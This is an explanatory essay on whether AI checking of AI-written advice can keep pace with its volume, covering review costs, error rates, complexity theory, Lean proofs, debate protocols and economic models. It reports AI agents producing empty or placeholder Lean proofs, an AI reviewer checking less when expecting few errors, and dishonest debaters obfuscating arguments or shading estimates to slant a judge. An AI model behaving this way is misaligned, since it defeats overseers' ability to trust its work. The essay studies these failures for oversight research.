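# Whether AI-assisted checking can keep pace with AI-generated advice

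## What it would mean for checking to keep pace

AI-assisted checking means using an AI model to judge, criticise or test advice, often written by another AI model, before a person acts on it. People use it because a model can now draft a market analysis or a summary of treatment options in minutes, while a person may need an hour or more to check whether the draft is right.

Many people ask for such advice. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and lists practical guidance among the leading uses. United Nations University, summarising an earlier study, put practical guidance at around 29% of use, though that category includes tutoring and workout plans as well as decisions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a narrower category and found that in roughly 6% of a million sampled conversations with its model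 Claude, people asked what they should do in their own lives, mostly about health, careers, relationships and money. Some wrote that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, so there may have been nobody else to check the answer.

People also act on the advice AI gives them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of the participants who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice.

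In workplaces, checking has usually been somebody's job, and that person could keep up because reading took less time than writing. *Agentic Code Review* (2026), an essay on software engineering, calls it a happy accident that senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, which let review keep pace. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that producing a plausible research paper used to take expertise and months of labour, which kept a good deal of bad work from ever reaching reviewers.

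*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from real professional tasks, measured the reversal. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, at a wage cost of $361, and about 109 minutes ($86) to review a finished one, a little over a quarter of the production time. The 2025 model GPT-5 produced its version 90 times faster than the expert, in about four and a half minutes and for less than a dollar, so the same review took 24 times as long as production. After counting the review and the expert's time to redo whatever failed, the 90-fold speed advantage shrank to between 1.12 and 1.39. A better model would need less redoing, but the expert would still have to review each draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that if an expert reviews every draft at this pace, even flawless drafts from a model as fast as GPT-5 could not make the work more than about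 3.6 times faster.

Reading is slow here because someone who receives finished work has to reconstruct the reasoning that its author did along the way. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that readers must do this before they can judge the work, and may need the same expertise as the author. An office can't simply ask its reviewers to try harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one AI action after another stop attending to what they approve.

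### Terms and tests

An *advising model* is the AI model that produces the advice, often called the generator or prover in research papers. A *checking model* is an AI model that judges the advice, also called the verifier, judge or critic. The same system can do both.

A checking model can go wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* passes flawed advice, and a *false rejection* flags sound advice. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats these as separate probabilities, because one says little about the other. *Residual error* is the share of advice that is still flawed after it has passed the check. It depends on both error rates and also on how much of the advice was flawed to begin with. If *f* is the flawed share before checking, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

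residual error = *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)).

What would count as keeping pace? Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on checking software at OpenAI, asks that people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. For advice in general, that breaks down into three tests:

- Cost per check: the money and human time that one verdict takes.
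- Latency: the time from receiving the advice to having a verdict on it. Latency climbs without limit if advice arrives faster than the checkers' throughput, the number of pieces they can check in a given time.
- Residual error.

Checking keeps pace if its cost, latency and residual error don't get worse as the volume of advice grows. Cost and latency are easy to observe. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, for instance, quotes $15–25 and about 20 minutes for an AI review of a software change, with approval left to a person. Residual error is much harder to observe because it consists of the errors that checkers missed.

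A checker can keep cost and latency low by letting errors through. One that approves everything costs nothing and answers at once, but it leaves the residual error unchanged. Some real checkers have come close to this. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 models released between 2023 and 2025 judged AI-written feedback on students' faulty programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved all of it would have been right more than nine times in ten.

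A capable checker can also become less thorough if it has reason to expect few errors. Lijo gave an AI reviewer short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up in company filings. In one condition, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figure through when Lijo told it the true rate. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. Using the time values in the reviewer's instructions, measuring only checking time would have shown a saving of 21 minutes per brief, but the lighter check also led to 135 minutes of later damage.

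A checker that flags everything lets nothing bad through, but it leaves people to review everything themselves. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in a written account with the same title as the talk, say they deliberately let OpenAI's code reviewer miss somewhat more problems to reduce false alarms, because people bypass a checker that is slow or noisy.

### Forty memos a day

Suppose an office receives 40 AI-written memos a day, and each needs 30 minutes of human checking. Two reviewers working eight hours each can check 32 a day. The backlog grows by eight memos a day and reaches 160 after 20 working days, so a new memo then waits five working days.

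Suppose a checking model screens the 40 memos first, passing 80% of sound memos and 30% of flawed ones. If four of the 40 are flawed, the model passes on average 28.8 of the 36 sound memos and 1.2 of the four flawed ones, so 4% of the 30 memos it passes are flawed. It sends the other ten to the reviewers, who need five hours in total instead of 20. This eliminates the queue, but a little more than one flawed memo a day goes out marked as sound.

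Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the alternative and on how the office uses the time it saves. The table is based on the generous assumption that human reviewers catch every flaw in what they review.

| Arrangement | Human hours per day | Flawed memos released per day | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check 32, the rest wait | 16 | 0 | grows by 8 a day |
| People check 32, the rest go out unread | 16 | 0.8 | none |
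| Model checks 40, people read the 10 it flags | 5 | 1.2 | none |
| Same, and people also read 22 of the 30 it passed | 16 | 0.3 | none |
| Model passes 80% of sound and flawed memos alike, people read the 8 it flags | 4 | 3.2 | none |

An office that adds the model and cuts its reviewers' hours releases more flawed memos than one that approves eight without reading them. An office that keeps its reviewers reading releases fewer than half as many. The last row is the most worrying because its checking model cannot tell good memos from bad, yet the arrangement looks like the best of the five on cost and latency. Its residual error is 10%, the same as with no check.

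The 4% also depends on how many of the advising model's memos are flawed. If that model got worse, so that 16 of the 40 memos were flawed, the same checking model would pass 24 memos, a fifth of them flawed. The checking model sends a quarter of all memos to people, so the two reviewers run out of hours when the total reaches 128 a day, four times their old capacity. Beyond that, the backlog starts to grow again.

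The example also applies the 30% as though every flawed memo were equally likely to slip through, which is wrong if the two models make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a very cheap checker that returns probabilities rather than text. It graded nine sets of material in 29 seconds for about six cents. Conventional AI judges cost at least 16 times as much and were often no more accurate. But on the items where Jev was most confident and most at odds with human raters, the conventional judges repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A second opinion from a conventional judge, though affordable, therefore adds almost nothing on those items.

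### Two opposed expectations

Some people expect that whatever makes advice easier to produce will also make it easier to check. Martin Monperrus puts this most strongly: "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He argues that human reviewers will eventually rubber-stamp output produced at machine speed, and that the only stable arrangement is for AI to do the reviewing too.

The checking model doesn't have to be cleverer than the advising model, because a check can be narrower than the task. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a system in which a checking model receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement it has to meet. Finding that a citation is missing takes less work than writing the report. Similarly, Trębacz and colleagues report that their code reviewer caught a large share of known serious problems while using a small fraction of the computation that writing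 the code had taken. But the test covered only problems that people had already found, and when the reviewer had less computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

The opposite expectation rests on the fact that a checking model's verdict is also AI output, which someone must decide whether to believe. If a person decides, human time is again the limit, and if another model decides, nobody has checked that model. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports that the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, who model falling automation costs in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), regard using AI to check AI as a "tempting shortcut" because two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce the same errors. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) adds that even a perfect checker would establish only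 whether the advice is correct. In high-stakes work, someone must also understand the advice and accept responsibility for its use.

Ma doubts that better models will fix this. Better generation lets one person produce many more plausible documents, and even with better checking tools, each document still has to be checked individually. People who gain from passing off weak work can also keep using weak models, however good the best ones become.

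Human judgment is an unreliable final check. In a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises, AI explanations made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. However, people can judge the checker by auditing a sample of memos instead of every one. If about 300 audited memos had no flaws, Lijo's rule would justify 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all memos are flawed. The sample does not need to grow with the number of memos, but the audit must be repeated when the model or the kind of memo changes.

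So the disagreement is factual. It depends on whether the checking model makes mistakes in different places from the advising model, and whether the advice can be split into claims that someone can check separately. A sales figure in a memo can easily meet both conditions, while the memo's recommendation to enter a new market may meet neither.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theorists can prove that checking an answer takes less work than finding one for certain exactly defined problems, but those proofs don't establish whether a given memo is that sort of problem. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a forum post, argues that the common intuition that checking is easier comes from a class of problems singled out because their solutions are easy to verify. Economists can model the effects on queues, wages and errors by assuming what checking costs and how many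 errors it catches, but the results are only as good as those assumptions.

Measuring shared error is the most direct way to test whether a second model adds information. It requires several models to answer the same questions, plus ground truth, an independent record of the right answers. Benchmarks also need ground truth, and they provide the false acceptance and false rejection rates that the memo calculation assumes. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found, surprisingly, that models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same problems. Benchmark results also become outdated quickly, and a rate measured on exam questions may not hold for memos.

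Only experiments with people can show whether someone who sees both the advice and the check makes a better decision. Most of these experiments are short and use artificial settings. Workplace records show real volumes, delays and costs, but they mostly cover problems that somebody noticed. For example, Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of an AI reviewer's comments, but logs of this kind don't include the flaws the reviewer didn't comment on.

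Cost and latency can be measured anywhere, but residual error only where somebody eventually learns the right answer. For a decision to enter a market or change careers, that may take years or never happen.

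## Complexity theory on when checking is easier than producing

For some problems, anyone who receives an answer can test it immediately instead of waiting years to learn whether it was right. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, defines these problems exactly. Its standard example is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT.

The puzzle has a list of variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables and a value for each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one of the three must hold. A solution is a choice of values that satisfies every clause. Suppose there are 100 variables and 430 clauses. Checking a proposed solution takes at most 1,290 look-ups, three per clause. Finding one by brute force could mean trying 2^100 possibilities, about 10^30. A computer that tried a trillion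 a second would need 40 billion years.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP lie outside P, but nobody has proved it. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

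### How hard finding is

The brute-force estimate overstates the difficulty. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 whose number of steps grows in proportion to 1.618^*n*, where *n* is the number of variables. At the same trillion steps a second, it cuts the time from 40 billion years to about 25 years. That is an upper bound for the worst possible formula, and the solvers engineers use every day usually handle a formula this small in under a second.

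Theorists expected the worst case to stay exponential. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on some formulas, for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm replaces the *n* in the exponent with roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows a little more slowly. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input.

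So finding a solution is only barely easier than theorists had believed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to brute force on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. According to Fortnow, the algorithm also gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that a weaker conjecture from 1990 remains plausible. The conjecture is that no algorithm can reduce the exponent from *n* to a lower power such as *n*^0.99. Whether P equals NP is still unknown.

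Even in the textbook case, nobody has proved that checking is fundamentally easier than finding, and the conjecture that it is concerns the hardest formulas of each size, which ordinary problems may not resemble. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow remarks that, apart from codebreaking, there are few real-world problems left for which anyone still needs P to equal NP. Easier finding changes how many proposed solutions arrive, but it doesn't make each one harder to check, since the 430-clause puzzle takes 1,290 look-ups however quickly the solution was found.

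The quick check also works only for claims that a solution exists. If someone claims that the puzzle has *no* solution, there may be nothing short to check. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes the difficulty as not knowing whether one has looked hard enough. Advice contains many such claims. A buyer can easily confirm that a supplier meets every requirement, but has to survey the other suppliers to confirm that none of them is cheaper. Some of these claims can still be checked easily. Linear programming, a mathematical method for planning things like production and deliveries, produces a certificate that lets anyone verify that no better plan exists under the stated constraints.

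### Proofs that a computer checks

Checking is easiest for mathematics written in a formal language. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which a person or an AI model writes a proof as code. A small core called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. It checks every proof the same way, regardless of the proof's length or how careful the author was.

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean. This took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines of code, which nobody needed to check line by line. The work also uncovered errors in the published human proof, including two faulty side conditions in the theorem's statement.

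The kernel checks whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions as the author wrote them down. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant, a problem Lu and colleagues ran into repeatedly. In one draft, the agents had to prove that two expressions were equal. They defined the first expression to be the second, so the proof was valid but empty. At another point, the code looked nearly complete because it contained only one explicit placeholder for a missing proof, but 114 of the 283 target statements were still unfinished. Lu and colleagues use the term "statement drift" for changes to a statement or definition that leave the intended claim unproved.

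Some shortcuts are easy to catch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had accepted, because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, so another program can check that list for the placeholder. A person has to read the definitions, though, to catch any that are logically fine but mean the wrong thing. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) adds that people must also examine the conditions attached to any imported theorems.

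How much reading is left depends on the project. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that picks out only the items whose meaning can affect a chosen theorem. It cut the number of items to read by 94–99% in three projects that were mostly proofs, and by 27.3% in one that was mostly definitions. Szeider read the formal statement of OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that it correctly expresses what was intended, though with a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's.

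A computer-checked result can also come with a wrong explanation. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but Lean had not checked the faulty proof. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They don't dispute the theorem, but they argue that readers who want to rely on the written proof's intermediate steps still have to check it.

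Understanding why a proof is correct takes time, partly because AI-written proofs can be hard to follow. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) reports that even experts found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read. Its author expects people to understand the proofs eventually, fix them where necessary and write clearer versions. A computer can therefore reliably confirm that a proof is correct long before anyone understands why.

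### Checking by asking questions

Few documents outside mathematics come in a form that a kernel can check. An *interactive proof* is another way to save work. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks the prover questions, choosing at least some at random so that the prover can't prepare for them.

Freivalds' test uses randomness to check a claimed product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. If the claim is that A times B equals C, the verifier multiplies both sides of the equation by the same random column of zeros and ones. If any entry of C is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time. Ten rounds, each with a new random column, accept a wrong product less than once in a thousand times, and for large matrices each round takes far less work than the full multiplication.

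The test works because an error anywhere in the table has a good chance of showing up in the result. Most written arguments lack this property. If an argument has 200 steps and one is flawed, a checker who reads ten steps at random finds the flaw 5% of the time. The checker must read 190 steps to find it 95% of the time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies the idea to a person questioning a language model about a claim that stays fixed throughout. In each round, the person picks something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence crosses a threshold set in advance. The person also rejects the claim if the rounds run out first.

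Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that this procedure keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, whatever the model outputs. But someone must first specify how often a check could pass a false claim and how often the person will make a mistake in carrying it out. More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the model may produce a bad answer or the person may make a mistake.

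Random checking can take many checks, as Zhang and colleagues show with a conference schedule that has to meet 20 requirements and violates one. A random check finds the violation one time in 20, so it takes 59 passed checks to bring the chance of a false acceptance below 5%. If a sound schedule has a 1% chance of failing each check by accident, it passes all 59 only 55% of the time. The organiser would do better to go through all 20 requirements once. Random checks are more useful when each one is likely to expose an error, as in Freivalds' test. For a matrix product, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five random checks can meet their error targets where direct multiplication with the same effort can't. They assumed how much mental effort each check takes, and their simulations involved no human participants.

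### Debate

An opponent who knows where the flaw is can spare the checker the random search. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name of debate, as a method of scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the original version:

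1. One model gives an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims.
2. A second model picks a claim to dispute.
3. The first model breaks that claim down further, and the two continue until the disputed claim is small enough for a judge to check directly.
4. The judge checks that claim, and the result decides the debate.

In a debate over a large change to a company's software, for example, the opposing model's objection may be that one function returns the wrong value. The first model's defense traces the function, which narrows the dispute to a single library call, and then to which version of the library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. In the 200-step argument, an honest opponent points to the flawed step, so the judge makes one check instead of 190.

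This saves human effort but adds delay. If each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, it takes eight rounds to get from 200 steps to one. Each round depends on the last, so they must happen in sequence, whereas ten people could check ten random steps at the same time. Splitting the disputed part into ten each round cuts the number of rounds to three, but gives the opponent more claims to assess in each. If the opponent can go straight to the flaw, no narrowing is needed.

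Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can use debate to settle questions far beyond the judge's reach, but their proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and others introduced in 2024, drops this assumption. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the protocol for arguments that depend partly on human judgment. At each step, the first model gives the probability that the step comes out as "yes". The two models then jointly generate a random number, which neither can control, to fix the outcome. If the opponent disputes a probability, it stops the process, and the judge tests that step alone. If the opponent never objects, the final answer stands.

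The number of judgments needed to test a step depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in those probabilities, not on the length of the argument. But the formula's constants are so large that, at a sensitivity of 1, it requires tens of millions of repeated judgments of the disputed step. Theorists often choose constants to make a proof simple, so a practical version might need far fewer, and the theorem shouldn't be used to estimate how many human judges would be needed. The protocol also requires the first model to write out its entire argument in a form that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that for software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

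Both versions treat human judgment as the standard of correctness. Experiments have to show how often real judges get the disputed step right.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Suppose the opponent knows that the conclusion of the 200-step argument is false but can't tell which step is wrong. It can only guess, with a one-in-200 chance of being right. A dishonest debater can create this situation deliberately by breaking an easy question into claims that are very hard to assess. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in her debate experiments.

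Their remedy, prover-estimator debate, changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, still breaks the question into claims. The estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each claim instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick one and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice can't show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and she loses.

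In the 200-step argument, Bob could assign a probability of 99.5% to every step. If he treats the steps as independent, the chance that all 200 are right is only 37%, which is low enough for him to reject the conclusion without identifying the flaw.

Bob can defeat a sound argument in the same way. If he had assigned 99.9% to every step, the chance that all were right would have been 82%. The verdict therefore depends on a difference of 0.4 percentage points per step, which Alice may be unable to dispute. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit their guarantee that an honest prover can win to *stable* arguments, which roughly means those where small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't much affect the conclusion. A long chain of steps that must all be right is likely to be unstable, while an argument that rests on several overlapping pieces of evidence may be stable.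 When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it, even if it is sound.

The main results are also limited to questions for which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that a judge could check given enough time, which excludes many claims that no better option exists. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average, and Bob may need somewhat more computing power than Alice. An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then became coauthors.

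A doubly-efficient debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a slanted picture of something else. The judge has to tolerate small errors in the stated probabilities, and Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use this slack to convey something unrelated to the question, by shading many estimates slightly in the same direction. No single estimate is far enough off to lose the debate, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, a debate might correctly establish that a market is worth $2 billion, while the facts chosen along the way all make one supplier look indispensable.

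Holland and colleagues measured how much information the transcript contains about a hidden fact, so their result doesn't show how far a person would be swayed. They propose that the opponent also look for a consistent lean across several rounds, which reduces the slack but gives the judge more work.

### The dispute between Leike and Wentworth

Alignment researchers have argued informally over the same question. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, holds that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields, so people can supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't do themselves. For example, comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one.

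Alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that, in general, checking is easier than producing. He traces the intuition to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

Critics replied that nobody has to accept every program. A customer who wants a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop, and a manager can return a memo whose argument is too hard to follow. This means rejecting some sound work, but it avoids the impossible task in Wentworth's example. Wentworth answered that this approach may not help against an author who is trying to deceive the checker, because a successful deception looks obviously right to the person it deceives.

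The critics then added a second checker to the argument. Security holes in software can be extremely hard to find, but once someone points one out, others can usually confirm it. They asked for an example of a real flaw that someone had found but couldn't get others to recognise. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so a lack of examples proves little. He also suggested that unreliable jury trials are evidence that people can hear a valid objection without recognising that it is valid.

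Another reply was that checking an answer need never be harder than solving the problem, because a checker can ignore the proposed answer and solve the problem from scratch. That is true, but it doesn't help an office that is short of time, because solving the problem again doubles the work. If the same model solves it both times, it may also repeat its mistake.

The critics have the stronger argument about programs, since people who ask for advice can usually insist on a form they can check. Wentworth's point about unnoticed failures is harder to answer. It applies to any record of successful checks, including the workplace logs that omit whatever the reviewers missed.

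### Whether advice meets the conditions

All these results apply only to precise claims. "The company should enter the Brazilian market" isn't precise until somebody says what would count as success, by when, and compared with what. An analyst could rewrite it as "under these six assumptions, entering gives a higher expected profit over five years than staying out", which a spreadsheet can check. Somebody must still decide whether the six assumptions are reasonable and whether five-year profit is what the company cares about, just as somebody must read the formal statement in Lean. Advice resembles the project made up mostly of definitions, where the tool could remove only about a quarter of the reading.

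The advice must also break down into checkable steps. Omissions are hard to check because a step that the author left out isn't on the list. A memo may contain nothing false and still fail to mention that a competitor is about to cut its prices. An opponent could dispute the claim that the memo covers everything important, but this is again a claim that something doesn't exist, in this case an important omission, and it has no short proof. Some advice also rests on a long chain of forecasts, each dependent on the last, and prover-estimator debate may reject it even if it is sound.

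Finally, debate needs an honest opponent that can find the flaw or, in the prover-estimator version, judge how likely each claim is to be true. The opponent doesn't have to be perfect. If it located the flaw in 40% of flawed 200-step arguments, it would catch eight times as many as ten random checks per argument would, with only one human check per argument. But that 40% is an average over different kinds of mistake. If the advising model and its opponent share a false premise about Brazilian import duties, the opponent has no reason to dispute that step, and extra rounds of debate won't reveal the error to the judge.

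## Economic models of the cost and delay of checking

A check that would find a flaw is useless if nobody thinks it is worth paying for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, presents the broadest economic model of when firms will pay for checking. The model predicts that firms will rely more and more on unchecked AI work unless governments and firms invest heavily in checking.

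### The gap between producing and checking

The model gives every task in the economy two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience.

The wage and experience are the human checker's. Feedback time is how long the right answer takes to emerge, which could be milliseconds for an error in a program or years for a venture capital investment.

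Catalini, Hui and Wu model a firm that automates a task when the machine costs less than a worker's wage. The firm can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the most it would pay for safety on that task. They define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. More computing power pushes the first share towards 100%. The gap widens because the formula for human checking doesn't include computing power.

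This subtraction can miss tasks that are automated but unchecked. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%. The gap is zero, but if only half of the automated tasks are among the checkable ones, 30% of all tasks are automated and unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge this and treat those tasks as the real danger. To measure the harm, they multiply the amount of AI work, the share of it that nobody can reliably check, and how far that work departs from what people wanted.

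Checking also becomes more expensive over time in their model. People gain experience by doing the work or practising it, and lose it at a steady rate. If AI halves the hands-on work and no practice replaces it, experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much. Hiring more experienced checkers may not lower the cost, because wages can rise faster with experience than speed does. If an expert with four times the experience earns eight times the wage, the check takes a quarter of the time but costs twice as much.

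Firms keep using unchecked work because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A firm spends on checking until another dollar would save it less than a dollar of its own losses. When customers or the public bear most of the loss, the firm spends less on checking and finds fewer tasks worth the cost. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work also won't pay extra for checking, which drives careful sellers out of the market. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance.

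Some of the model's assumptions are questionable. The formula multiplies the wage by the feedback time, as though the firm had to pay an expert for the whole wait, so a market-entry decision that takes three years to play out costs about 1.6 million times as much to check as a program whose test takes a minute. Catalini, Hui and Wu justify this by counting the expert's liability during the wait as a cost. That makes sense for an insurer who guarantees the outcome, but much less sense for an analyst who spends an hour comparing a memo's figures with its sources, since the hour costs the same however long the decision takes to play out. The model also treats work as sound once a firm can afford to check it, so it leaves out cases where human checkers approve faulty work.

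### Letting AI do some of the checking

Firms in the model can replace the human checker with an AI one. A check then costs the lower of the human cost and the computing cost, and as the computing cost falls towards zero, firms can afford to check almost everything. But Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that the advising and checking models share blind spots, so they multiply the rate at which AI work drifts from people's intentions by a "correlation penalty" far above 1. The firm records more and more checked work while the work gets worse, which they call false confidence.

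The drift depends heavily on the size of the penalty, which Catalini, Hui and Wu don't estimate. In their equation, the drift is proportional to the penalty times the gap. If AI checks shrink the gap to a tenth of its former size, a penalty of 5 halves the drift and a penalty of 20 doubles it. They say that AI checks close the gap only on paper. But if the real gap doesn't shrink at all, the AI checks must be catching almost nothing, which researchers can test.

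A more basic objection is that a human and an AI can share a single check. Ma divides the work of checking a scientific paper into parts, some much quicker than others, and argues that a better-structured paper saves time for every later reader. A checking model could find the passage behind each claim and redo the arithmetic, leaving the reviewer to judge the argument. If that cuts the reviewer's time from 30 minutes to ten, the labor cost of the check falls by two-thirds with no change in the reviewer's wage or experience.

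Catalini, Hui and Wu partly accept this. They say that tools for inspecting AI work lower the cost to verify, and they want society to invest in them. But these tools come from outside their model. In the model itself, greater computing power automatically makes production cheaper, while a person's check gets faster only if somebody invests in that separately.

To represent the objection properly, the model would need a mixed check:

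cost to verify = wage × remaining human time + price of computing.

The remaining human time would have to fall at an empirically measured rate as AI models improve. Each mix of human and AI checking would also need its own false acceptance rate in place of the assumed penalty, based on how often the two AI models make the same mistakes.

If the volume of advice doubles every year and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers must halve the time they spend on each item every year to keep up. After three years, a check that took 30 minutes would have to take less than four. AI assistance might make that possible for checking a memo's figures, but it seems unlikely to do so for judging a recommendation to enter a new market.

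### What the computing costs

Language models process text as tokens, which in English average about three-quarters of a word. A model can read the tokens of a document in parallel, but it writes them one at a time because each depends on the previous ones. Reading therefore uses the hardware more efficiently, and providers charge less for it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its Claude Fable 5.2 model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The ratio is also five to one for Anthropic's smaller current models and in OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-6 models, though OpenAI's ratio falls to 3.75 to one on long inputs.

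The table measures costs in units of the price of reading one token. Writing a token costs five units. The example is a 3,000-token memo based on 60,000 tokens of sources. In a shallow check, the checker reads only the memo and writes a short verdict. In a deep check, it also reads the sources and writes 8,000 tokens, including its reasoning.

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Units | Price with Fable 5.2 |
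|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the memo | 0 | 3,000 | 15,000 | $0.12 |
| Write the memo with 20,000 tokens of reasoning | 0 | 23,000 | 115,000 | $0.92 |
| Read the sources, then reason and write | 60,000 | 23,000 | 175,000 | $1.40 |
| Shallow check | 3,000 | 200 | 4,000 | $0.03 |
| Deep check | 63,000 | 8,000 | 103,000 | $0.82 |

When the cost of writing includes only the memo's own words, the shallow check costs about a quarter as much as writing, and the deep check costs almost seven times as much. But the advising model also reasons before it writes the memo, and providers bill that reasoning as output. If the reasoning takes 17,600 tokens, writing the memo costs as much as the deep check. If it takes 20,000 tokens and the model also has to read the sources, the deep check costs only 59% as much as writing.

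Any comparison of the two costs therefore has to count the same things on both sides. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) counts all the tokens read and written at every stage of a check, including reasoning. The total can grow quickly, since one of the paper's tests had a model judge each suspected error 16 times.

Rereading the same text is cheaper still. Anthropic charges Fable 5.2 users a fortieth of the normal reading price for text cached from an earlier request. If the 60,000 tokens of sources are already cached, the deep check costs 44,500 units, or 36 cents. For a one-off memo, though, the sources will be cached only if the checking model also wrote the memo. The discount then applies only to a checker that is especially likely to repeat the advising model's mistakes.

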